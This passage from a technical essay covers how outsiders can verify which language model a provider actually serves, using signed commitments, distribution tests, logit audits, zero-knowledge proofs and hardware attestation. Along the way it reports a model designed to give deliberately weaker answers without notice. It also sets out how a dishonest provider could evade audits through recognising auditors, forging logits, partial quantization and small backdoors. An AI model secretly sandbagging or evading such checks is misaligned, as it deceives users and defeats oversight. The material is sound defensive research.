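A publisher can also change how much computation a model uses without changing its weights. Fable 5 reasons in hidden text before it answers, and according to Anthropic's documentation, developers control the depth of this thinking with a setting called effort. Lowering the default effort would save the publisher money but probably make answers to hard questions worse.

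### Three models called deepseek-v4-flash

An announced redirect can replace the weights behind a name altogether. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows what a program received if its author wrote "deepseek-v4-flash" in April and never changed it:

| From | Model that answered |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | The preview version of V4-Flash |
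| 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash-0731, with the same architecture and size but a new final stage of training |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, from a new family with a different architecture |

DeepSeek announced all three. In September, it kept the old name working so that existing programs would not fail, but this also meant that nothing in those programs alerted their owners to the new model. On 17 October, it likewise put an updated model behind the successor name, "deepseek-flash", and told developers that they did not need to change anything.

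DeepSeek (2026) also announced a plan to redirect requests for its larger model, V4 Pro, to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, at V4.1-Flash's lower price, until V4.1-Pro was ready. It reported tests in which V4.1-Flash did better on performance, cost and speed. DeepSeek cancelled the plan before it took effect, citing user demand, so many customers evidently wanted to keep the model they had. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the cancellation on 11 September in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026).

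DeepSeek's pages record this poorly. The news post of 10 September still has the redirect announcement, while the cancellation appears only in the change log. That entry is also dated 10 September, so DeepSeek probably edited it a day later. A customer who found only the news post would wrongly conclude that V4.1-Flash had answered all V4 Pro requests since 14 September. An append-only log would show both statements in the order DeepSeek made them.

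Redirecting V4 Pro's requests to V4.1-Flash would not have changed the digest of V4 Pro's weights. IT之家 lists peak prices of 27 yuan per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for V4 Pro and 8 yuan for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek intended to charge the lower price for redirected requests, but a less open provider could redirect them secretly and keep charging the higher price.

### Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at once

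OpenAI updated a model under the same name in one product and left the old version running in others. On 6 August 2026, paying users of its chat service ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider to set how much effort it puts into an answer. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, explains that Codex, a programming tool, and ChatGPT Work still used earlier versions of Sol and of a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The card labels the versions by month, as July and August. OpenAI said it split them because it had optimised the new Sol for everyday chats.

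The announcement was open, but if OpenAI had signed one digest for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex and another for the same name in ChatGPT, a monitor comparing them could not have distinguished an honest product decision from equivocation meant to deceive some users. Adding the month and the product to the signed statement would remove the ambiguity. It would also help researchers, since a paper that reports results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August 2026 could be about either version.

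### The Maverick that Meta did not release

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version, but many readers assumed that the ranking applied to the model they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

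A digest would have helped most in this case. If LMArena had published the digest of the tested weights next to the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have hashed the files and found that they did not match. LMArena would have needed to run the files itself or trust Meta to report the correct digest for a model on Meta's servers.

### Committing to everything that affects an answer

Return to the hospital, and suppose that its supplier now runs the X-ray program on its own servers and has added a language model that writes the reports. To cover the whole service, the supplier can draw up a list of eight entries:

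1. The weights, including any adapters
2. The tokenizer and templates
3. The system prompt
4. The classifiers and routing rules, which decide which model answers
5. The fallback models
6. The numerical precision and the software that runs the model
7. The decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and the default effort
8. Any changes made while the model runs, such as steering vectors

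The supplier turns each entry s_i into a leaf with its own secret random value r_i and combines the leaves in a Merkle tree, like the one for the eight tensors:

L_i = H(0x00 || r_i || s_i)

The supplier then signs a statement containing the root, the eight leaf hashes, the name of the service, the product it runs in and the time the settings take effect. Every change requires a new statement in a public log. If the supplier reuses r_i for each unchanged entry, outsiders can see which entries differ between two statements without learning any entry's contents.

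The four cases would have left different traces:

| Case | Digest of the weights | Entries that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden restriction becomes visible | The same | 4 and 8, and possibly 3 |
| "deepseek-v4-flash" moves to V4.1-Flash | Different | 1, and probably most others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is updated in ChatGPT but not in Codex | Probably different in ChatGPT, the same in Codex | 1 and 7, for ChatGPT only |
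| Maverick as tested and as released | Different | 1, and possibly 3 |

Some services treat users differently on purpose. The Fable 5 system card mentions A/B tests before release, in which a company assigns some conversations to one version and some to another. The tests covered 40,000 conversations for each model on claude.ai and another 40,000 for each in a programming tool. Routing may also depend on the account, the topic or how busy the servers are. The supplier can commit to any such rule by putting it in entry 4, for example that 5% of conversations go to a new version. The hospital then knows that the rule has not changed, but it still doesn't know which version wrote a particular report.

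### Keeping routing rules secret

A publisher has good reasons to keep some of these entries private. Knowing a classifier's exact threshold helps people evade it, and a competitor could copy a system prompt. The random values r_i hide an entry's contents from everyone except an auditor to whom the publisher opens it.

Even so, the leaf hashes show when something changed. If entry 4 changes an hour after someone reports a way around a safeguard, an attacker learns that the publisher has responded. The publisher could hide this by choosing a new r_4 every day, so that the leaf changes whether or not the rules do. But then only an auditor who opens the entries can tell that the rules have stayed the same, and the hospital no longer can. Even with a constant r_4, users will stop paying attention to the entry if the publisher updates its classifiers every few days.

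The publisher can list everything that may happen to a flagged request while keeping the classifier's weights and threshold secret and updating them as often as necessary. Listing "Opus 4.8 answers, and we tell the user" reveals little to an attacker. For the original restriction on Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to list that the model may deliberately give a weaker answer without notice. It did disclose this in its system card, but a short public list would have been harder to overlook.

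Anthropic's stated concern about probing is more difficult to meet. Every notice tells the user that a request was flagged, so someone can vary the request until the notices stop. A commitment to the rules does not prevent this. One compromise is to delay the notice. With each answer, the publisher would send a receipt

C = H(r || H(request) || route)

where "route" records which model answered and whether anything weakened the answer. The random value is essential here because there are only a few possible routes to guess. Later, the publisher opens the receipts to the user or opens a random sample to an auditor. Anthropic already keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for safety purposes, so an auditor could compare receipts with records during that period. Delayed notices would make probing slower, but a researcher with a weakened answer would have to wait too.

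Receipts and signed settings record what the publisher claims to have done. A dishonest publisher can sign one set of settings and run the model with another, unless proofs about individual answers or attested hardware show that the signed settings were the ones used.

### Comparing samples of answers

Outsiders don't need a provider's cooperation to test whether a hosted model's answers have changed. The hospital can send the same prompts in March and June and compare the results. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, two different answers to one prompt don't show that the model changed. The hospital has to compare the distributions of answers, meaning how often each answer occurs.

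Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of answers from a reference, such as a copy of the weights that the tester runs, and Q the distribution from the service. The hypothesis to be tested is that P = Q. Their preferred measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

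Here x and x′ are independent answers from P, y and y′ are independent answers from Q, E means the average, and k measures how similar two texts are. A simple k counts the positions where both texts have the same character. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

For a prompt that the model answers only "yes" or "no", let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the model says "yes" 80% of the time in March, two March answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If it says "yes" 60% of the time in June, two June answers match with probability 0.52, and a March answer matches a June answer with probability 0.56. The discrepancy is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

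Even if the model hasn't changed, the discrepancy between two real samples will differ slightly from zero, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to set it is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups thousands of times, and compute the discrepancy each time. The tester reports a difference if the discrepancy between the original samples is larger than 95% of these values. The test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the model is unchanged. Its power is the probability of detecting a real change.

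Gao and colleagues tested altered versions of open models, including some with reduced precision. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. Testing 31 services at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false alarms on average, so chance alone does not explain the 11.

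### How many answers a test needs

For a yes-or-no prompt, a standard formula gives the number of answers n that the hospital must collect in each month to have 80% power with a 5% rate of false alarms:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The hospital needs 79 answers a month to detect a fall in the share of "yes" answers from 80% to 60%, and more than 25,000 a month to detect a fall from 80% to 79%.

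A hospital that tests every day at the 5% level would also get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about one every three years, but raises n from 79 to 171.

The hidden restriction on Fable 5 would have been very hard to find this way. If it affected 0.03% of traffic, a tester would need to send about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and one weak answer would not be enough to show a restriction. Someone who suspected the restriction could have tested the right topics, such as the design of chips for AI. But the restriction was there from the day of release, so there were no earlier answers to compare with, and nobody outside the developer had the weights.

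### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since reduced the number of answers needed and made the tests harder for a provider to recognise. A dishonest provider that sees the same prompt ten times in a row may guess that someone is testing it and send those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu and colleagues avoid this by sending each prompt to the service once and generating many answers to it with their own copy of the model. They score every answer with that copy and rank the service's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when there are 99 local answers. If the ranks over many prompts bunch together, the models differ. The method requires a copy of the weights, so it works for open models like Llama but not for Fable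 5.

Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses these values to detect model changes. The method requests a single token of output many times and averages the reported values, which vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues found that it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It requires only earlier measurements, not a copy of the weights, but a provider can disable it by no longer reporting probabilities.

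*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the answers themselves. The idea is to look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and to ask for answers at a low temperature. Let d be the difference between the model's internal scores for tokens A and B, and T the temperature. If no other token is in contention, the model picks A with probability

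1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a tie, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. Suppose a small update raises d to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only to 52.5%, and the formula above gives a sample size of about 6,300 answers. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 73%, and 66 answers are enough. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs about one thirtieth as much as existing ones. They easily found suitable prompts for models that answer directly. Models that think first are harder to test this way, and Anthropic does not let developers turn off Fable 5's thinking or see it in its original form.

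All of these tests need a baseline. After DeepSeek retired V4-Flash, customers could no longer collect answers from it through DeepSeek's service. A customer who had saved none could make a comparison only by running the old weights or finding someone who still ran them.

### Different causes of the same change

Suppose the hospital's test shows convincingly that "yes" answers have fallen from 80% to 60%. The supplier may have retrained the model so that it says "yes" less often. It may have left the weights alone and raised the temperature from 0.5 to about 1.7, which would also lower the rate from 80% to 60%. Or it may be sending 40% of the requests to a cheaper model that says "yes" 30% of the time, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. All three changes produce the same distribution of answers to this prompt, so repeating the prompt cannot distinguish them.

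Testing more prompts can narrow down the causes. Raising the temperature moves every yes-or-no answer closer to an even split, so if "yes" rises from 80% to 90% on some prompt, a higher temperature can't be the only cause. But a new system prompt, lower precision and light fine-tuning can each shift many answers in irregular ways. So can harmless changes, such as a new date in the system prompt or new server hardware that rounds numbers differently. Some of the 11 services that differed from Meta's weights may have lowered the precision to save money, while others may have used a different template or had a software bug.

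A statistical test covers only the prompts in it, so one that finds no difference can still miss a backdoor. Such tests are therefore most useful as a reason to ask questions. If the supplier has logged commitments to its settings, the hospital can ask an auditor to open the entries that changed around the time the answers changed. Otherwise, the hospital has to accept the supplier's explanation or remain unsure of the cause.

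## Proofs that an answer came from the committed model

A supplier can log the digest of a secret model with 70 billion weights but answer the hospital's requests with a model that has 8 billion. Every signature, inclusion proof and tree head will still be valid, because nothing in an answer depends on the digest.

To show that an answer came from the model with the published digest, the supplier has to provide evidence about the computation itself. It can prove exactly that the model produced the answer, which takes many times as much computation as producing the answer, or it can record something about every answer and let an auditor check a few of them.

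### Why two honest runs can disagree

In the simplest check, an auditor with access to the weights repeats the computation and compares the answers. This often fails even if the supplier is honest, because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Graphics processors usually add in a finer format, so their errors are much smaller but have the same cause.

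A language model adds up thousands of products at a time, and the order of addition, which can change the result, depends on the hardware and software. *TAO* (2025) lists legitimate reasons for results to vary: chip makers' programs reorder additions or merge operations, and parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The number of requests a server processes together can also change the result.

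Most of these differences are harmless until the model chooses its next token. It uses scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can change the choice, and every later token depends on it. The auditor and the supplier can therefore get different reports from the same weights. To avoid false accusations, a verifier must either allow some deviation or require the supplier to run the model in whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result everywhere.

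### What IMMACULATE records and proves

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, allow some deviation. Their system audits hosted language models whose weights stay secret. The publisher first announces a hash of the model at full precision. To answer requests, it may run a faster version in bfloat16. At each step, it records the logits from which it picked the next token. Along with the answer, it sends the user a commitment to them:

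C = H(r || ℓ_1 || ... || ℓ_N)

Here ℓ_i are the logits at step i, N is the number of steps, and r is a random value that also determines the random choices between tokens.

A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every logit would take a lot of space. Guo and colleagues let the publisher record only which tokens had the highest logits, typically the top 20. They estimate that even the largest open models need about a kilobyte of records per token. The publisher can delete these records after an agreed period if nobody requests an audit.

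The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Only after receiving an answer and its commitment does the auditor reveal its identity and ask for a proof. The publisher then reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same tokens as in the original answer so that a near-tie cannot send the two runs in different directions. At each step, it measures the distance between the recorded logits and the recomputed ones. The proof has to establish four facts:

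1. The rerun used the model whose hash is public.
2. The recorded logits match C, and the chosen tokens follow from them.
3. The answer and the number of tokens on the bill match those choices.
4. The reported distances are correct.

The auditor learns the distances but not the weights. The third fact matters because some services charge for reasoning that the user never sees.

The rerun starts from the user's prompt. If the supplier adds its own system prompt, it has to commit to that as well, or answers from the committed model would fail the check.

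Total variation, one measure of distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the committed model gives "fracture" a 70% chance and "normal" 30%, and the recorded logits imply 55% and 45%, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15.

### What the audits caught

Guo and colleagues compared the promised bfloat16 version of four open models with two ways of cheating. One was to run the same model in FP8, an 8-bit format that is cheaper to compute with. The other was to substitute a smaller model, Llama 3 8B for the 70B version or Qwen3-14B for the 32B version. The table shows the share of steps at which the distance from the full-precision model was more than 0.1:

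| Model | bfloat16, as promised | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

The differences are large over thousands of answers, but a single answer is harder to judge. The auditor flags an answer if the share of its steps with a distance above a threshold t1 is greater than t2. With thresholds set to keep false alarms to about one in 100,000, a single audit caught the smaller model in 42% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, but caught FP8 in only 1.3% to 10.3%. In a 200-token answer from Llama 3 70B, the promised version would average 0.03 steps with a distance above 0.1, and the FP8 version would average 3.4. A few such steps in a short answer are therefore suspicious, but a rule that flagged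 every such answer would also accuse some honest publishers.

The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation. None of the few thousand honest answers was flagged, but that is far too small a sample to measure a rate of one in 100,000. Guo and colleagues estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model of rare events to the most extreme honest results. With some other threshold settings, their estimate for Qwen3-32B rose to six in 100,000.

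Recording and committing to the logits reduced the servers' throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The rerun in each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer and did not produce a cryptographic proof. Instead, the prototype ran it inside an Intel TDX enclave, a protected part of a processor that the auditor has to trust. The experiments show how well the distances separate honest and dishonest answers, but not whether it would be practical for a publisher to prove the distances without trusted hardware.

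Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest publisher cheats to save money or inflate its bills, cheats on at least 10% of requests, and cannot tell the auditor from other users. Their threat model excludes a publisher that targets one hospital. It also excludes a restriction as rare as the hidden one on Fable 5, which Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic.

A publisher might also commit to false logits that are closer to the promised model's logits than those of the model it actually runs. Guo and colleagues argue that computing better logits within the same budget would amount to running a better model, which a publisher seeking the best quality for its money would already be using to answer. This argument does not cover a publisher willing to spend extra to deceive someone.

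### How many answers to audit

Let p be the share of answers that the publisher substitutes and d the probability that an audit of a substituted answer catches it. One random audit then catches the publisher with probability pd, and m independent audits all miss with probability

(1 − pd)^m

If the supplier substitutes 5% of its reports and every audit of a substituted report succeeds, 100 audits all miss with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Solving the formula for m gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch:

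| Substituted answers (p) | Chance of catching one (d) | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 10% | 42%, the lowest rate for a smaller model | 70 |
| 10% | 1.3%, the lowest rate for FP8 | 2,303 |

Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the auditor would flag an honest publisher's answer about once a month, so Guo and colleagues reject a publisher only if the auditor flags at least four answers in a day. With p = 10% and d = 1%, a cheating publisher would have four or more answers flagged on at least 30% of days. Its chance of having fewer than four flagged every day for a month is at most 0.7^30, or about 0.002%.

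The number of audits needed does not depend on how many answers the service gives, so auditing adds proportionally less work for large services. Each audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is less than 0.3% of a day's work for a service that gives a billion answers a day, but at least 120 days' work for a supplier that writes 10,000 reports a day. The small supplier could spread the audits over ten months, at ten a day. But if it substituted 10% of its reports for a week, the 70 audits in that week would have a 7% chance of flagging any substituted report.

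### Keeping the choice of audits secret

These calculations assume that the supplier doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will check. If it did, it could use the committed model for those requests and a different model for the rest, and no number of audits would catch it.

In IMMACULATE, the auditor reveals itself after each answer, so the supplier can remember the auditor's account, payment card or network address and answer its next request honestly. Questions copied from a well-known test can also reveal the auditor. The auditor therefore needs fresh accounts and realistic questions.

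Another option is to audit answers given to real users. Each evening, the supplier would log a Merkle root over all the commitments it had sent out that day. A public random number published the next morning would determine which 100 to audit. Each hospital could check that its own commitments were included under the root. This prevents the supplier from recognising the auditor. However, a verifier needs the prompt to check a proof, and a hospital may not be allowed to share the patient's findings in it.

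The supplier must also face a penalty for refusing an audit. If it can claim to have lost the records whenever the auditor selects a substituted answer, d falls to zero. A missing proof therefore has to count as a failed audit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark scores

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a language model, the statement is

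y = F(W, x, r)

meaning that the committed weights W, given the prompt x and the random seed r, produce exactly the answer y. There is no tolerance, so an audit of a substituted answer catches it practically every time.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmark scores. The publisher runs its secret model on a public test set and attaches to each result a proof that includes the digest H(W). Anyone can then confirm that one fixed set of weights achieved the score, which a signature on a claimed score would not show. If the hospital later doubts a report, it can ask for a proof about that report and check that the proof contains the same digest.

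The publisher can send an answer immediately, save the data needed for the proof, and compute the proof later or only on request. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". They also suggested random challenges to reduce the computation required. They demonstrated the method on small models, including image classifiers and a language model that needed a separate proof for each token.

The publisher still chooses the test and how much of the result to reveal. It can combine the proofs into one that shows only the overall score, which keeps competitors from seeing the individual answers. But South and colleagues note that detailed results can reveal biases that a single overall score would hide, such as a face-recognition system working better on white and male faces.

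### How a sumcheck ties an answer to the weights

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying weights by intermediate values and adding up the products. The sumcheck protocol, which most provers for large models use, checks such a sum without repeating it. Take the values 3 and 5 and the weights 2 and 4. The sum of their products is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line a(x) = 3 + 2x passes through the two values at x = 0 and x = 1, and w(x) = 2 + 2x passes through the two weights. The prover multiplies them and sends the result:

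g(x) = a(x) × w(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. It then picks a random point, say x = 7, and checks that g(7), which is 272, equals a(7) × w(7) = 17 × 16. To show that w(7) is 16, the prover opens its commitment to the weights at that point, which ties the calculation to the published value. The prover still has to justify a(7), which depends on the previous layer, so the proof works backwards through the network until it reaches the prompt.

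If the prover claimed a sum of 27, it would have to send a different g. Two different curves of this kind cross at no more than two points, so a check at a point chosen at random from billions almost certainly exposes the false one. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

A commitment must have a special format to be opened at a random point, so the publisher would have to log this commitment along with the file's ordinary digest.

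### What exact proofs cost in 2026

Proofs are slow to generate partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs use exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published overhead figures for several systems. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a new prover and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

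| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 graphics processor | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Ordinary server processors | 0.34 to 0.47 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | One H100 graphics processor | 0.009 s |

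Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable because the hardware, input lengths and security levels differ. Some published figures are also estimates. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves a model layer by layer and partly extrapolates its times for a GPT-2-sized model.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. At public rental prices, proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proving all 10,000 of the supplier's daily reports at that length would cost $640, and proving a random 100 would cost $6.40. Since exact proofs make d practically 1, those 100 audits would have only a 0.6% chance of missing a substitution affecting 5% of reports.

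To get this certainty, the supplier has to serve the hospital a different model, because Sable proves that answers came from a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg found that this version's top choice for the next token matched the bfloat16 model's at 86.3% of positions, and that it was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof doesn't cover the original model, so the hospital should test the whole-number version before approving it.

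The two newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choice of tokens. The random seed depends partly on a value from the user, so the supplier cannot try several seeds and send the answer it likes best. A FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, and an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it accepts a reply that the publisher cut short as if it were complete.

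Unlike Sable, however, FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model, which would take 200 days at 100 audits a day. Sable is therefore meant for open models. Sable's proofs are also large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. Checking one takes 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes.

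### Committing to activations and checking random paths

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid most of this cost by checking a tiny part of the computation. Their protocol, from March 2026, uses the network's activations, the intermediate values that its units (or neurons) compute. Each activation depends on those in the layer before:

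a_j = φ(w_1j a_1 + w_2j a_2 + ...)

Here w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, and φ is a fixed function.

The publisher has already committed to the weights. With each answer, it sends the Merkle root of all the activations. After receiving the root, the verifier sends a random number, which selects one unit in the output layer, one of the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input. For every unit on this path, the publisher reveals the activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them, with inclusion proofs. The verifier recomputes each activation on the path and checks that it matches the revealed value.

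Anchuri and colleagues rejected the simpler method of checking units at random because different models often have similar activations in their early layers, so many random checks would pass even if the answer was wrong. A path always includes the late layers, where models differ most, and ends at the input, which the publisher cannot change.

They tested model substitution on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, where they compared the base model with its chat version. The activations differed measurably on every path they tested, though only slightly in the early layers. They then tried to forge activations that fit both a false answer and the committed weights. In a very small network, the forgeries came close in some layers but never in all at once. In Llama-2-7B, every forgery left a clear gap. The main experiments did not measure how much honest runs vary across hardware, so they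 do not establish a threshold that separates rounding errors from small changes to the model.

On one desktop computer, committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Checking the path proof took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM's proof. The path proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

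The path proof also guarantees much less. If a forger changes one unit in a layer of N units, a random path has only a 1/N chance of detecting the change. For a layer of 4,096 units, a 95% chance would take about 12,300 paths. Each path reveals all the weights that feed into its units, so that many paths would also reveal about 95% of the layer's weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the check on each path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole network.

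Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, also commit to activations, but check the layers that matter most for the output. This added 0.97% to the publisher's computing time for a Llama 2 model. They caution that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance", since a publisher can also commit to the activations of the wrong model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that in such schemes the unchecked part of a committed computation can still be invalid. It distinguishes between sampling requests and sampling parts of one request. In the formula above, checking more answers raises m, and checking more of each answer raises d.

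### Changes small enough to pass

Any check that tolerates rounding errors will also tolerate deliberate changes of the same size. To set IMMACULATE's thresholds, the publisher runs both the promised version of its model and a forbidden version, such as FP8, on the same questions inside an enclave. For each possible t1, the auditor finds the largest t2 that still catches 5% of the forbidden version's answers, then chooses the pair with the fewest false alarms. The thresholds are therefore tuned to a particular kind of cheating. The mildest change Guo and colleagues tested was FP8. A publisher that used FP8 for only some layers would probably leave smaller deviations and be harder to catch.

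Combining many audits would help detect a publisher that does this regularly. At the measured rates, 100 answers of 200 tokens each from Llama 3 70B would contain about 3 steps with a distance above 0.1 if the publisher were honest, and about 37 if it used FP8 for a tenth of the answers. Deviations may cluster in a few difficult answers, so the auditor would have to measure how much the total varies for honest publishers before relying on this comparison.

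Other methods narrow the tolerance. TAO gives each operation in the network its own error limit. *VeriLLM* (2025) compares a model's internal values. It found that a 7-billion-weight model gave nearly the same values on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, while a quantized version (with weights rounded to fewer bits) differed much more. *DiFR* (2025) has the publisher and the verifier use the same random seed, so almost all their tokens should agree. It detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but 4-bit rounding is much coarser than FP8. The verifier also has to trust a reference copy of the model, which is easier to arrange for open models than for secret ones.

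A verifier that accepts more kinds of hardware and software needs a wider tolerance. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem in quantized model files, where honest conversions can differ slightly between software environments. A rule loose enough to accept all five known pairs of honest versions caught every altered model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed. In a model with 1.1 billion such weights, changing a million of them would stay below that level. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues planted in a Qwen model changed 0.019% of its parameters, about a tenth of the 0.2% level.

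If the supplier commits to a clean model and serves one with a backdoor, an audit that tolerates rounding errors will probably miss the substitution, just as a comparison of sampled answers would. An exact proof would fail on any request, because the altered weights do not match the commitment.

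## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and rollback in secure hardware

A processor can sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which takes far less computation than proving every step of an answer. Apple uses such statements, called attestations, in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service launched in 2024 for requests too demanding for the AI models on iPhones and Macs. Before a phone sends any data, it checks that the server is running software whose digest is in a public log.

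*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) traced which tasks use PCC. Proofreading a text stays on the device, while summarising an email goes to PCC. Apple's software makes this choice without telling the user and offers no setting to keep everything on the device.

### How a phone chooses a server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original description of the design, sets out a check with five steps:

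1. Before a server goes into service, Apple issues a certificate for keys held in its Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that guards secrets.
2. When the server starts, it runs only code that Apple has signed, and it records digests of that code. This is measured boot, and the resulting digests are the server's measurement.
3. The server signs an attestation that ties its measurement to a public encryption key.
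4. The phone checks the certificate and the attestation, then checks that the measurement matches a release in the log.
5. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers that passed can read it.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's rule as a formula. For a server program B with measurement m(B) and a log L, the phone accepts B if

VerifyAttestation(m(B)) and m(B) ∈ L

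A server running unlisted software cannot decrypt any request it receives, whereas an audit of answers can expose a substitution only after the user has relied on the answer.

PCC also makes it hard to single out one user. An outside company relays each request and hides the phone's IP address, and the equipment that assigns servers receives nothing that identifies the user. This protects against equivocation, because an operator that cannot tell its users apart cannot easily give one of them a different model. However, Dittmar and colleagues found that the single-use tokens authorising requests contain a value that can link several requests to the same longer-lived token. Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that processes the request.

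### Are the weights in the log?

The check detects a changed model only if the measurement covers the weights. Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC" and to publish the operating system, applications and other relevant executables. It does not mention weights, which are data, in this promise. Apple says that models have the same integrity protection as code, the kind it uses for system files on a Mac. This should stop an intruder from altering a model on the server's disk. But Apple can approve any number of models, and this protection gives the phone no way to check which one is running.

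Apple's newer documents also treat some files separately from the main software. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, dates an expanded edition of Apple's PCC security guide to 7 July 2026. The contents list it recorded includes a page on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a running server's behaviour. It is unclear from the list whether these assets include weights. Dittmar and colleagues found that a request specifies its model, adapter and tokenizer by name, for example "instruct_server_v1.base". These names, like DeepSeek's model names, can stay the same when the weights change.

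These documents do not establish that the log contains digests of PCC's weights or adapters, so users should not rely on it to reveal a changed model. The two possible arrangements would have different consequences:

| Event | If the measurement covers the weights | If the server loads signed weights separately |
|---|---|---|
| Apple installs a new model | The measurement changes and needs a new log entry | The measurement stays the same |
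| Apple adds an adapter for one task | The measurement changes, if it covers adapters too | The measurement stays the same |
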